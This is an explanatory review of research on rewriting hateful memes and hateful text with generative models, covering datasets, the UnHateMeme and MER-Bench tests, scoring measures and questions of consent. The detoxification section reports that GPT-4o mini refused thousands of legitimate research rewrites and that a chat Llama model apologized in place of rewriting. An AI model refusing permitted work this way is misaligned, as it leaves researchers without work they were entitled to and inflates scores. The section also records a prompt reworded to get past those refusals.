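# Rewriting hateful memes with generative models: the case for and against automated correction

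## What it means to correct a hateful meme

An internet meme is usually a picture with a short text laid over it, which people copy, alter and pass on, mostly as a joke. A hateful meme has the same form but attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Computer scientists studying hateful memes long concentrated on finding them so that platforms could act on them. In *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, Van and Wu (2023) used software to rewrite a meme's text so that it no longer attacked anyone and people could still share it. They believed they were the first to try this. The process is meme correction, and in later versions the software may change the picture too. It relies on a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and text together and answers in text.

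Van and Wu took their definition of hate from *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a 2020 paper by Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook. It covers direct or indirect attacks on people for characteristics that include ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation and disability. An attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Mocking a hate crime also counts. The definition excludes attacks on famous people that are unrelated to these characteristics, and attacks on groups that perpetrate hate, such as terrorist organisations, but it treats equating a terrorist organisation with a whole ethnic group as hateful. Other researchers define hate differently, and people who apply the same definition often disagree about a given meme.

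A meme can be hateful in two ways. In unimodal hate, the image or the text is hateful by itself, as a slur is regardless of the picture behind it. In multimodal hate, the image and the text are each harmless alone and become an attack only when combined. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with a mean but not hateful meme that puts the line "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk.

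Now take a mild, invented case. A photograph shows a half-built bridge that stops in mid-air over a river, and the caption reads "Karvonians build everything this way". There is no such country as Karvonia, but the meme makes a statement of inferiority about a nationality, so it falls under the definition. The hate is multimodal: over a photo of a handsome finished bridge, the same caption would be a compliment. Here are two possible corrections, both of which keep the photo:

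- "My group project, week nine"
- "Teamwork builds bridges!"

Neither line attacks anyone, and neither preserves the original meaning, which was the insult. The first still jokes about the gap in the bridge, but the joke is now on the person posting. The second drops the joke and is bland enough for an office poster. Much of the argument over meme correction is about the difference between these two kinds of rewrite.

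### Why finding the hate is not enough

A detector labels a meme as hateful or not, and it can choose the right label for a bad reason. Sharma and Patil (2026) raise this problem about meme classifiers in general in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*. They point out that most of a meme is context and that a single word, gesture or background symbol often decides its meaning. They assembled 9,895 memes from six earlier datasets covering hate, harm and sarcasm, and recorded whether the deciding detail in each is in the text, the image or both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines vision-language models' explanations as well as their verdicts, and finds that the models still tend to miss context and irony in hateful memes. The errors it lists include correct verdicts based on flawed reasoning.

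A detector that flags the bridge meme merely because it contains the word "Karvonians" still classifies it correctly. A corrector that relied on the same cue would replace the word and produce "Foreigners build everything this way", which leaves residual harm, meaning hateful content that survives the rewrite. Or it might replace both the caption and the photo, which is over-modification, a change to more than the hateful part. To avoid both errors, the model has to identify the joke, its target, and the part of the meme that connects them.

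### The task as a formula

Van and Wu stated the task in mathematical terms. Detection is a function *f* that takes an image *v* and a text *t* and returns a label, hateful or not hateful. Correction is a function *g* that takes a meme already known to be hateful and returns a new text:

*g* : *V* × *T* → *T*, with *t′* = *g*(*v*, *t*), such that the pair (*v*, *t′*) is not hateful.

*V* and *T* are the sets of images and texts. The picture stays as it was.

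This requirement is very weak because nothing in it ties *t′* to *t*. Wherever the picture is harmless, a function that returned "It's a rainy day!" for every meme would satisfy it, as would one that returned an empty caption. The formula has no term for humour or for meaning preservation, which is how far a rewrite still says what the original said. It is therefore looser than detoxification, the older task of rewriting abusive text to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning. The formula may also have no solution if the picture is hateful by itself, because a new caption may not remove the hate.

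In practice, the prompt (the written instruction to the model) narrows what counts as a correction. Van and Wu told LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, to be serious and critical and to write a harmless caption that "promotes positive views" of the picture, but they did not mention humour. A model that follows this instruction exactly will choose "Teamwork builds bridges!" over the line about the group project.

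In a later paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025), the same researchers, Van and Wu, let the system replace the image, the text or both. They also added a second criterion, image-text coherence, which requires the new meme's image and text to make sense together. The rainy-day caption is their example of a rewrite that fails it. Their prompt for new text specified a tone similar to the original, and their prompt for choosing a new image specified a humorous message. But the people who evaluated the results judged only whether the meme was hateful and whether its image and text fitted together, so a rewrite that was no longer funny could still get full marks. The later pipeline in *Labels or Input?* (2025) also includes humour in its prompts, but only in the one for the image, which follows a prompt for a non-hateful and "bias-reducing"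 caption.

A system that can change either the image or the text has to decide which to change. Van and Wu put two steps before the rewriting. The first classifies the hate as unimodal or multimodal. If it is unimodal, the second identifies whether it comes from the image, the text or both. If it is multimodal, changing either one is enough, because the hate exists only in the combination. For example, the bridge meme could be corrected by editing the image to show a finished bridge.

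GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did the sorting and classed 349 of 490 hateful memes, about seven in ten, as unimodal. But the test set was designed so that only one hateful meme in five was unimodal. In a large share of cases, then, the model located the hate in one half of a meme that annotators had made harmless by changing the other half. This mismatch matters less than it might, since replacing the text also works on multimodal hate, but it suggests that GPT-4o did not reliably identify where the hate lay.

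### Corrections made by hand

To build that dataset, people corrected large numbers of hateful memes by hand, three years before Van and Wu asked a model to do so.

Kiela and colleagues wanted a test that no detector could pass by using the words alone or the picture alone. They started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States, then removed duplicates and images that were not memes, which left 162,000. Trained annotators from an outside company removed memes that were not in English or that contained material such as nudity or calls to violence. The team also removed memes with slurs, since these are by definition hateful from the text alone, leaving about 46,000 candidates.

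The team could not license the original pictures, so annotators searched Getty Images for stock photographs to replace them. A replacement had to preserve "the meaning and intent of the original meme", and if the annotators found none, they discarded the meme. They rebuilt the remaining memes with the new pictures, and different annotators rated each one on a three-point scale from definitely hateful to definitely not hateful. The paper gives the number of ratings per meme as three in one place and five in another. Experts settled serious disagreements between annotators.

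The annotators then tried to correct each hateful meme by making "benign confounders", which Kiela and colleagues define as a minimum replacement image or text that flips the label from hateful to non-hateful. For the skunk meme, one can replace the animal with a bunch of roses, or keep the animal and change the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a harsher pair. The word "blast" reads as an explosion under a photo of a man in traditional dress, which makes the meme a racist stereotype, but it means a good time under a photo of friends dancing at a concert. Kiela and colleagues' finished dataset held 10,000 memes, and the annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

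Benign confounders make up a large part of the collection. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, count 3,200 of them among the 8,500 training memes, slightly more than the 3,050 hateful ones. (The names are a trap. Kiela and colleagues call a meme with a new picture an image confounder, while Lippe and colleagues use that name for a meme that keeps its picture and gets a new text.)

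These pairs show that a small edit can often remove the hate, but they aren't model answers for meme correction, because the annotators made them to fool detectors and didn't need to keep them funny. Kiela and colleagues remark that the altered skunk meme is no longer mean, "but just a statement". They applied a test of meaning and intent only at the earlier stage, when the hate was supposed to survive a change of picture. For removing the hate, they required only a small change and a new label, which is close to what *g* requires.

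The selection also makes the task look easier than it is, because it excluded memes with slurs and memes whose picture had no stock equivalent. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the Facebook set with 2,840 memes from Pinterest and estimated that about 15% of the Pinterest memes were text on a plain background and 7% were screenshots, often of conversations. Almost everything in the Facebook set was a caption over a photo. The formula assumes that image and text can be cleanly separated, but with a screenshot of a chat, it is hard to say what picture the rewrite should keep.

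### Who has agreed to the rewrite

The formula is also silent on who sees *t′* first, and on whether anyone wanted it. Software can step in at three points.

When rewriting happens before posting, the software offers the author a milder version to accept, edit or ignore. *DeMod* (2024) presents one such tool, built on ChatGPT, that flags toxic content in a user's own post, explains the problem and proposes changes. The author has consented to the rewriting and, although readers have not, they see something the author chose to say.

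A platform can alter a message in transit, after it is sent and before it is received. The games platform Roblox began doing this to swear words in its chat in March 2026. In an example from Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!". Roblox notifies everyone in the chat that the text has changed, and still counts the original as a violation. Because the notice comes after the change, neither the sender nor the receiver has consented to that particular rewrite. At most, both accepted the platform's rules when they joined.

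Rewriting on display takes place on the reader's own screen. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built a browser extension that alters Reddit posts according to what its user has asked not to see. It marks each altered post, and everyone else still sees the original. They designed it for private sensitivities, such as food photos for someone with an eating disorder, and note that people widely expect platforms to deal with hate speech. The same mechanism could also be applied to hateful memes. A Karvonian tired of the bridge joke could read the line about the group project while everyone else read the insult. The reader would have consented to the change, but the meme's author would not have, and may never find out about it.

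The alternatives to rewriting are more familiar. Removal takes the meme down for everyone. A warning label leaves it up behind a notice, and the reader decides whether to look. Reduced reach keeps the meme up but shows it to fewer people. Counterspeech leaves the meme as it is and replies to it. Software can help here too. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) studies a browser extension that drafts replies with the user.

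### The case for and the case against

Proponents begin with people who mean no harm. Somebody finds the bridge meme funny, has never met a Karvonian, and shares it without picturing how one would read it. Van and Wu call such memes "unintentionally hateful", and they offer correction to help users who like satirical jokes but worry about whom they might hurt. A rewrite shows this person which part was the problem and gives them a joke they can still share, whereas removal teaches them little and leaves them with nothing to post. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh add an argument about proportion in moderation generally. Removal and reduced reach affect a whole post even when only one element of it does harm, so readers lose the rest too. If software can take out that one element, they argue, acting on the whole post is excessive.

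One objection to automated correction is that the task is too easy to satisfy. Any harmless text will do, so a system can turn a joke into a slogan and record a success. Rewriting is also not clearly milder than removal for the author, because an unrequested rewrite puts the author's name on words they never wrote, while removal leaves nothing to read. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, who favour transformation, leave open when reframing a message becomes misrepresenting it. People who hate on purpose will decline a rewrite offered before posting. If the platform rewrites their memes anyway, they look friendlier than they are, and the people they dislike may have good reason to want to know that. Whoever runs the system also decides what counts as hateful, and the same system will soften a political insult or a complaint about the government as readily as a slur. Kiela and colleagues warned that better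 systems for reading memes could be used for censorship. Whether anyone has the right to alter another person's joke is also a legal question. Most of these objections lose their force when the author asked for the rewrite and saw it before anyone else did, and they are strongest when a platform changes the meme after the author posts it and before others see it.

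## Tests of models that rewrite memes

In November 2023, Van and Wu ran the first test of meme correction, using LLaVA to write a new caption for each of 50 hateful memes from Facebook's collection. Their version of LLaVA used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. In the prompt, they asked for positive views and not for humour. They also stated that the meme was hateful and unfit for sharing, so LLaVA did not have to detect the hate itself.

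Seven raters of various ages, genders and backgrounds independently judged whether each of the 50 new memes was still hateful. By majority vote, 46 (92%) were not. Individual raters' totals ranged from 41 (82%) to 46 (92%).

Van and Wu tested only fifty memes. If they had drawn them at random, 46 successes would fit a true rate anywhere between about 81% and 97%, but they describe the memes only as "selected". They also tested no simpler method, such as using the same remark about the weather every time, which might have scored well too. It is therefore unknown how much better LLaVA did than a method like that. The model was evidently much better at writing something harmless than at recognising hateful memes. When Van and Wu asked it whether memes from this collection were hateful, it got 63% right, in a test where answering "no" every time would have got 51%.

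The published examples indicate what counted as success. One caption used the word "black" for the man in the picture, and LLaVA replaced it with "beautiful" and added praise of diversity. The new captions tended to stay on the topic of the old ones and say something positive about it.

One failure involved a meme that attacked Shia Muslim men with a sexual stereotype. LLaVA changed the subject to enjoying delicious food, but overlooked a religious dietary rule. The new caption seems harmless unless the rater knows about that rule.

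### UnHateMeme, step by step

By April 2025 Van and Wu had replaced the single prompt with a chain of prompts to GPT-4o, in a system they named UnHateMeme. The bridge meme would go through it like this:

1. GPT-4o receives the meme with a definition of hate and classifies it. The right answer here is multimodal, so GPT-4o can skip the step of tracing the hate to the image or the text.
2. A new caption takes one more prompt. A new image takes several. GPT-4o describes the picture it wants in a short sentence, say a finished bridge in the sun. CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match sentences, finds the four closest matches in a collection of non-hateful images, and GPT-4o picks one of the four.
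3. If the meme keeps its picture, the old lettering has to come off. One program finds the lines of text, a second traces the shapes of the letters, and a third fills the gaps with plausible background.

The system does not generate images, so it can only offer pictures already in the collection. Van and Wu planned to add an image generator later.

One test ran a rewriting system on 490 hateful memes. GPT-4o classed 141 as multimodal, and the system made two versions of each, one with a new image and one with a new caption. The other 349 got one version each, for a total of 631 rewrites. For comparison, a "naïve" method used the same prompts but chose at random, once per meme, whether to replace the image or the text. Seven experts from AI and the social sciences rated the results, with at least three rating each meme. They judged, yes or no, whether the meme was hateful and whether its image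 and text made sense together.

| Rewrites | Number | Not hateful | Image and text fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate in the text | 280 | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Hate in the image | 38 | 86.8% | 76.3% |
| Hate in both | 31 | 100% | 96.8% |
| Multimodal hate | 282 | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| All UnHateMeme rewrites | 631 | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| Random replacement | 490 | 60.2% | 81.8% |

(The running text of the paper has the first two rows the other way round, with 280 memes hateful because of their image. The table is probably right. *Labels or Input?* reports that most hateful memes in the same collection pair a harmless picture with a hateful caption.)

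UnHateMeme beat random replacement by 28 points on hate and by less than three on coherence. One would expect this, because both methods wrote captions and chose pictures in the same way and differed only in whether they looked for the hateful content first. The different totals do not explain the gap in hate, because counting each original meme once, and averaging the two versions of the multimodal ones, gives a non-hateful rate of about 90%.

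The failures of the random method also support GPT-4o's sorting, which looked doubtful because GPT-4o found far more unimodal hate than Facebook's researchers had designed into the test. If four in five of these memes had been hateful only because of how the image and caption combined, replacing either one would usually have worked, and random replacement should have failed roughly a quarter of the time, but it failed two times in five. Perhaps many captions that an annotator could make harmless with one well-chosen photo still read as insults over most other photos.

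The multimodal row has the weakest result on hate, with 50 of the 282 rewrites still hateful, although in theory changing either the image or the caption is enough. GPT-4o may have misclassified some memes, or the new half may have combined with the old one to form a new insult. Van and Wu do not report separate results for new images and new captions here, so it is unclear which change is safer.

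The system scored best on memes that were hateful in both image and text. It replaced both, and got a perfect score on hate and a nearly perfect one on coherence. Neither question to the raters mentioned the original meme, so the system didn't have to preserve any of it. By these measures, replacing a meme with an entirely different one would count as an ideal correction.

Van and Wu argue that the tone survives, but they base this on examples. In one, the old and new captions both end in a question, and in another, both begin "me watching". One rewrite turns an attack into a remark about security in Paris and the importance of safety measures everywhere. Another is about recycling, and a third puts an old caption over happy people at a pride parade. These rewrites keep the meme's sentence form but may lose the joke.

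### The missing 26 memes

A meme fit for sharing has to pass on both questions. Van and Wu put the number that did at 434 of 631, or 68.8%, and this cannot be right if their table is. By the table, 73 rewrites were still hateful and 98 were incoherent. Even if no rewrite had both faults, that makes only 171 failures, which leaves 460 successes. Put as a formula with the numbers that passed each question:

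number passing both ≥ 558 + 533 − 631 = 460

The published figure is 26 below the minimum. Random replacement has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. Of 490 memes, 295 were non-hateful and 401 were coherent, so at least 206 must have been both, but the paper reports 205. The percentages match the counts, so an error in one percentage does not explain the discrepancy.

A stricter way of counting could explain the discrepancy. Suppose one of three raters finds a rewrite harmless and coherent, another finds it harmless but incoherent, and the third finds it coherent but hateful. The rewrite passes if each question is decided by its own majority, but fails if a majority of raters must find it both harmless and coherent, because only one does. This is a guess, since the paper describes no such rule. The only posted version, dated 30 April 2025, has no correction.

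If the table is right, between 72.9% and 84.5% of UnHateMeme's rewrites met both criteria, compared with between 42.0% and 60.2% of those made by random replacement. UnHateMeme therefore leads by at least 12 points. The 68.8% figure falls below its range, so it would be unwise to quote it as UnHateMeme's success rate.

### MER-Bench: a new mood for the same meme

What Van and Wu's formula lacked was any tie between the new meme and the old one. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MER-Bench*, supply one, though for a neighbouring task. They start from reappraisal, a term in psychology for changing how one feels about a situation by seeing it in another light. A model receives a gloomy or angry meme and a target emotion, and has to return a meme *M*⁺ that relates to the original *M*⁻ as follows:

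*a*(*M*⁺) ≈ *a*⁺,  *S*(*M*⁺) ≈ *S*(*M*⁻),  *ℓ*⁺ ≈ *ℓ*⁻

Here *a* is the emotion a viewer perceives, *a*⁺ is the target emotion, *S* is the situation (who is in the meme and what happens), and *ℓ* is the layout. "It's a rainy day!" would fail the middle condition for almost any meme.

The memes are far from hate speech. Nie and colleagues began with 10,005 memes from an existing collection and kept the 6,695 with a clearly negative mood. They then dropped unreadable memes and duplicates, 735 with "sensitive or inappropriate content", and 737 that were unsuited to the task. Of the 3,117 left, 1,026 were to be changed from sad to happy, 1,020 from tense to relaxed, 937 from angry to calm and 134 from bored to excited. Excluding sensitive content will have removed much of the material that a tool for correcting hateful memes would need to handle.

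Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rewrites for the reference versions, and people checked them. They accepted 1,126 of the final 3,117 unchanged, made small changes to 1,421 and substantially rewrote 570. Even with hateful material excluded, people changed nearly two out of three of the proposals they kept.

Nie and colleagues then tested 14 image-editing and image-generating models. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the output. It scored most qualities from 1 to 5, which Nie and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and combined in three parts:

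- **Target alignment** = *H* × the harmonic mean of the emotion scores for picture and caption. *H* is 1 if the main emotion is the intended one and 0 if it is not. A harmonic mean stays low when either number is low: for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, where the ordinary average is 0.5.
- **Content fidelity** = *C* × the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three quality scores, for the picture, the caption and the whole. *C* is 1 if the layout is intact and 0 if it is not.
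- **Shift strength** = (1 − e^(−*αS*)) / (1 − e^(−*α*)), where *S* is now the size of the emotional change. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a moderate change already earns most of the score.

The final score is the geometric mean of target alignment, content fidelity and shift strength, with a tiny constant added to avoid problems with zeros. For example, a rewrite that conveys the intended emotion, with 0.9 for its picture and 0.6 for its caption, has a target alignment of 0.72. If its layout is intact and its quality scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, its content fidelity is 0.65. With a shift strength of 0.9, its final score is 0.75. If the model had scrambled the layout, content fidelity would be zero and the final score nearly zero, although a plain average of the three parts would still be 0.54.

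The name "content fidelity" overstates what the second part measures. The picture score covers whether the visuals are clean and readable, and the caption score covers whether the lettering is legible and well placed. There is no separate score for whether the meme is still about the same thing. The judge considers this only as one of several factors in the score for the whole meme, and when scoring the caption's emotion, which belongs to target alignment.

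The results, on a scale from 0 to 100, for seven of the 14 models:

| Model | Intended emotion reached | Caption's emotion | Caption quality | Layout intact | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | 79.5 | 92.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 75.1 | 80.9 | 50.7 | 85.8 | 69.4 |
| FLUX.2 klein, 4 billion parameters | 74.3 | 74.4 | 25.4 | 84.6 | 61.1 |
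| Z-Image-Turbo | 65.7 | 93.9 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 31.0 |
| Step1X-Edit | 45.5 | 5.2 | 49.5 | 97.9 | 25.1 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 13.2 | 1.1 | 42.2 | 98.2 | 6.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | 51.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The model ICEdit scored lowest of all, at 1.9. The models struggled more with captions and layout than with drawing. Stable Diffusion, the oldest of the 14, scored highest for picture quality but close to zero for its captions. Z-Image-Turbo wrote the best captions but ruined the layout nine times out of ten. Step1X-Edit and InstructPix2Pix kept the layout by changing very little, and they rarely gave the caption the new mood. Memes on stock templates scored lowest of any picture type, averaging 34.7 across the models, compared with 39.0 for pictures of animals and objects. That is discouraging for meme correction, because so many jokes depend on a well-known template.

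The final scores also look stricter than they are. They match what one gets by putting each model's *average* scores into the formula. For the larger FLUX model the three averages are 0.757, 0.628 and 0.950, whose geometric mean is 0.767, and the published score is 0.768. A model can therefore earn its emotion points on some memes and its layout points on others. Z-Image-Turbo could not have reached 31 if a meme had to succeed at everything at once, given that it kept the layout in only 9% of cases. For the larger FLUX model, the share of memes with both the right emotion and an intact layout must lie somewhere between 67% and 80%. (The published shift scores also fit the curve only without its denominator, and with *α* = 3. This lowers the totals by less than 2% and leaves the ranking as it is.)

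Nie and colleagues checked the judge against four experts, who scored 100 of the outputs, and found strong agreement. They had tried four ways of ordering the judge's instructions and kept the one that agreed best with the same experts, so agreement on new memes may be a little lower. They also compared the models only on the 2,711 memes for which all 14 produced usable output, which excluded any meme that a model refused on safety grounds. For hateful memes, how often each model refuses would be one of the first things to measure.

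Of the tests so far, *MER-Bench* takes the most care to preserve the original meme, and it also comes closest to what critics of rewriting fear. Nie and colleagues suggest using the technique to reframe posted memes constructively for the community. They add that a good reappraisal must keep what the meme is about, but anger often has a cause and can be a large part of the meaning. For example, a meme in which a tenant rages at a landlord attacks nobody for a protected characteristic, and a calm version would remove the complaint.

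### Questions nobody put to the raters

None of these studies measured whether the rewritten memes were funny, though this can be done. In *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), people rated newly generated memes for humour on a scale from 0 to 5. A model specially trained to make memes scored 2.68, compared with 2.39 for the model it was based on. More than 91% of the same memes passed an automatic check for whether they looked human-made. A meme can therefore look real but be only moderately funny, and the same may well be true of a harmless, coherent correction. Raters would have to score the hateful original as well to determine whether the rewrite lost any humour, because the original may not have been funny either. Using a model to do the scoring, as *MER-Bench* does, is risky because *From Perception to Punchline* found models' ratings of memes unstable and relied on human raters instead.

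No one asked the memes' original authors whether they would post the rewritten versions. That would be difficult with the Facebook memes, because annotators rebuilt them from other people's posts and the original authors took no part in the tests. Van and Wu's raters were experts looking at strangers' memes, so they had no personal stake in keeping the jokes.

The tests also don't deliberately include the people whom the memes attack. Van and Wu recruited raters of different races, ages and genders in 2025 but did not match them to memes, so a Muslim may or may not have rated a rewritten joke about Muslims. Matching would catch mistakes like the caption about delicious food. A Karvonian might also object to "Teamwork builds bridges!" over the same half-built bridge, on the grounds that everyone remembers the old caption.

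Every test began with memes already identified as hateful or negative. A working system would have to identify them itself, and GPT-4o, with a detailed prompt, labelled 75.5% of the memes in the 2025 test set correctly. With a simple prompt, it described one meme with a hateful label as "lighthearted and silly". A working system would also flag and rewrite some harmless memes, and no study has examined what happens to those. Sharma and Patil's dataset could be used to measure over-modification in general. They marked the deciding detail in each meme, using a model to screen the candidates and people to review them. A test could check whether a rewriter changes that detail and nothing else, but so far they have used the set only to test detectors.

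The tested models are also ageing, and there appears to be no published test of correction on hateful memes with a model released in 2026. Newer models may be better suited to the work. The data for *InternVL-U* (2026) included examples made specifically for meme editing, each with a picture, an edited version and the editing instruction. The edits kept as much of the original content and style as possible. A rerun with a newer model would probably improve on the earlier 88% rate of harmless rewrites, but there is no earlier humour score for comparison.

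### Rewritten memes as training data

Some researchers rewrite hateful memes to train detectors rather than for anyone to share. Detectors learn misleading associations from their training memes, such as treating the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate because it often appears in hateful captions. One remedy is to train the detector on similar but harmless memes that mention Muslims. Human annotators made such memes for Facebook at great expense, and *Labels or Input?* uses models to make them instead.

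The procedure has four steps. One model describes the background picture, ignoring the lettering. A second model checks the description and the caption separately for hate, and only memes with a hateful caption and a harmless picture go on to the next step. GPT-4o mini then rewrites the caption. It must keep any mention of the targeted group but make it respectful. Finally, Gemini 2.0 Flash generates a new meme from the description and the new caption, so the new picture only resembles the original photograph.

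This produced 2,479 memes, and training on them slightly improved most detectors. The best model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed hate and false alarms, rose from 69.6 to 71.3. The score of RoBERTa, a text-only model, rose from 47.2 to 52.5, while one image-only model got slightly worse. Accuracy barely changed. Several of the gains are no larger than the stated margins of about two points, and the added memes made the training set about 16% bigger, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

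People also rated 200 of the new memes beside their originals for layout, background, caption and overall quality. The ratings did not cover humour or remaining hate. Seven of the 200 had no caption, others had misspellings, and one removed a person's disability from the picture along with the insult. That last change is a minor flaw in a training set, but it would matter more to someone who wanted to post a picture of that person, because it alters how the person looks.

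*PrismAgent* (Ding, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses rewriting inside the detector. A model writes two new captions for a meme's picture, one as a well-meaning person would write it and one as a malicious person would. The system looks up three similar memes for each version, including the original, and works out an interpretation from them. It then judges the original meme three times, once using each interpretation, and goes to a final round if the verdicts differ. With a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, this raised accuracy on the Facebook memes from 64.0% to 66.8%. The reported scores are for detection and do not measure the quality of the well-meaning captions.

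*PrismAgent* produces a nastier version of every meme it examines, using the same model that writes the kind version but with a different prompt. A model that corrects memes can therefore easily be made to worsen them. *Labels or Input?* avoids generating new hateful content on principle.

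## Tests of models that rewrite hateful text

Van and Wu did not ask raters whether a rewritten meme kept the meaning of the original. Studies of text detoxification routinely measure this. They are therefore the best evidence so far on how much of a message survives rewriting, although none of them includes pictures or measures humor.

### How researchers score a rewrite

Most studies use three measures, all computed by software. Non-toxicity is the share of rewrites that a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, labels as free of abuse. Meaning preservation is usually a similarity score from a second program, which converts the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is 1 for identical texts and falls as the lists diverge. Fluency is the share of rewrites that a third program labels as well-formed sentences.

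Some researchers combine the three. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, use a joint score:

*J* = average of (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

Each rewrite scores either 1 or 0 for non-toxicity and for fluency, so one that is still abusive gets a total of 0, however close it stays to the original. "It's a rainy day!" would pass both tests but lose most of its points on similarity, a penalty that Van and Wu's formula lacks.

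On 671 toxic sentences, rewrites by people averaged a *J* of 65.4 out of 100, and the best model that Yu and colleagues trained scored 69.6. They conclude that the model outperforms human annotators. But it scored within half a point of people on non-toxicity and fluency, and its lead came from similarity to the original (82 against 77), which may only mean that people reword more freely.

Scoring methods that barely try is a good way to find out what the measures pick up. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, did this with social media posts that annotators had labelled hateful:

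| Method | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post left unchanged | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Toxic words deleted | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Rewrite by GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Rewrite by a smaller model trained on GPT-4o mini's | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The classifier rated about three in ten of the hateful posts as non-toxic before any rewriting. Some of those ratings were probably correct. One post, for example, says that its writer hates people who agree with everything, which attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. But the classifier was trained on toxic comments in general and is likely to miss politely worded hate. It would miss this in the rewrites too, so their score of 0.98 is probably too high. Deleting the toxic words lowered the similarity score only to 0.96, which shows that this score gives a slur very little weight, even when the slur was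 the whole point of the post.

### The posts that dropped out

GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model from OpenAI, produced the rewrites in that table. Yuan and colleagues gave it 11,905 hateful posts from four earlier collections, and it refused to rewrite 4,103 of them. A longer prompt, which warned that adding personal comments "would destroy the translation system", got it to rewrite 474 of these. The researchers dropped the remaining 3,629 and paired the other 8,276 posts with their rewrites to form a dataset named ParaDeHate. The model's fees came to $3.39, which partly explains the appeal of using a model instead of human writers.

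GPT-4o mini also checked its own rewrites for meaning and toxicity, and the procedure was to discard any that failed. But 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 is exactly 8,276, so either every rewrite passed both checks or the count of refusals includes the failures.

The score of 0.98 covers only the posts that were not dropped. If it holds for all the pairs, about 68% of the original posts ended up with a non-toxic rewrite (0.98 × 8,276 / 11,905). A platform would need the lower figure, because it cannot drop the posts its model refuses to rewrite. The dropped posts are also unlikely to be a random sample. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such texts may be meaningless or "inherently irredeemable". But nobody tried to rewrite them by hand, and the 474 recovered posts show that some refusals depended on the prompt.

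Refusals can also inflate a model's scores. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, tested a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which often apologized instead of rewriting the text. Apologies are polite and grammatical, so the model scored 98% for non-toxicity and 99% for fluency. Only its low similarity score, about 0.20, revealed the problem. Yu and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. When they gave the newer Llama 3.1 five examples to follow, it refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences and scored 66% for non-toxicity. If they had counted the refusals as non-toxic, it would have scored 98%.

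Before turning to hate speech, Yuan and colleagues tested their method on toxic text in general. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a 2022 collection that includes rewrites by paid crowd workers. They then trained one copy of a small model on the human rewrites and another on GPT-4o mini's. The two copies removed toxicity about equally well (0.96 with human rewrites, 0.98 with machine rewrites). The copy trained on machine rewrites was more fluent (0.91 against 0.71) but scored lower on similarity (0.70 against 0.85).

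The paper calls this comparable quality, but that is a generous description of a 0.15 gap in similarity, the measure that distinguishes detoxifying a text from writing something nice. The gap may exaggerate how much meaning is lost, since Khondaker and colleagues note that the human rewrites in ParaDetox often just delete the strong words, and deletion scores very well on similarity. Someone has to read the looser rewrites to judge whether they have lost anything.

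### Small edits against free rewriting

In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had 31 annotators compare two ways of rewriting 60 English texts with a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. For the confined version, the prompt listed the harmful words and told the model to change only those. For the free version, it asked for a respectful sentence with the same meaning. Every annotator judged both versions of every text without knowing which was which, and either chose the more appropriate one or said there was no clear difference. A method won a text if it got more votes than the other method and more than "no clear difference".

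Free rewriting won on 39 items and confined edits on 15, with six undecided. Free rewriting won 26 to 1 among the 30 items labelled mild, but lost 14 to 13 among the 30 labelled strong.

This is surprising, since stronger abuse would seem to need more rewriting. The annotators' reasons help explain it. When they chose the confined edit, 42% said mainly that the other version changed too much and 27% that theirs kept the meaning better. When they chose the free rewrite, 36% said that the other version left too much harm in and 29% that theirs removed more. Over-modification accounts for roughly two-thirds of the choices of the confined edit and residual harm for a similar share of the choices of the free rewrite, and a rewriter that avoids one problem runs into the other.

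Three of the texts show how:

- "You're a fucking waste of space" became "You're a waste of space" with the confined edit, which removes the swear word and keeps the insult. The free version was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", and it won by 25 votes to 4.
- A text calling someone a liar and a fraud kept its accusation in the confined version, which said the person was "not being entirely honest". The free version spoke of a possible misunderstanding and proposed to clear it up. The confined one won by 23 to 8.
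- In "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", the confined edit replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful". Almost every word survived, and the criticism turned into a compliment with an odd ending. It lost by 26 to 4.

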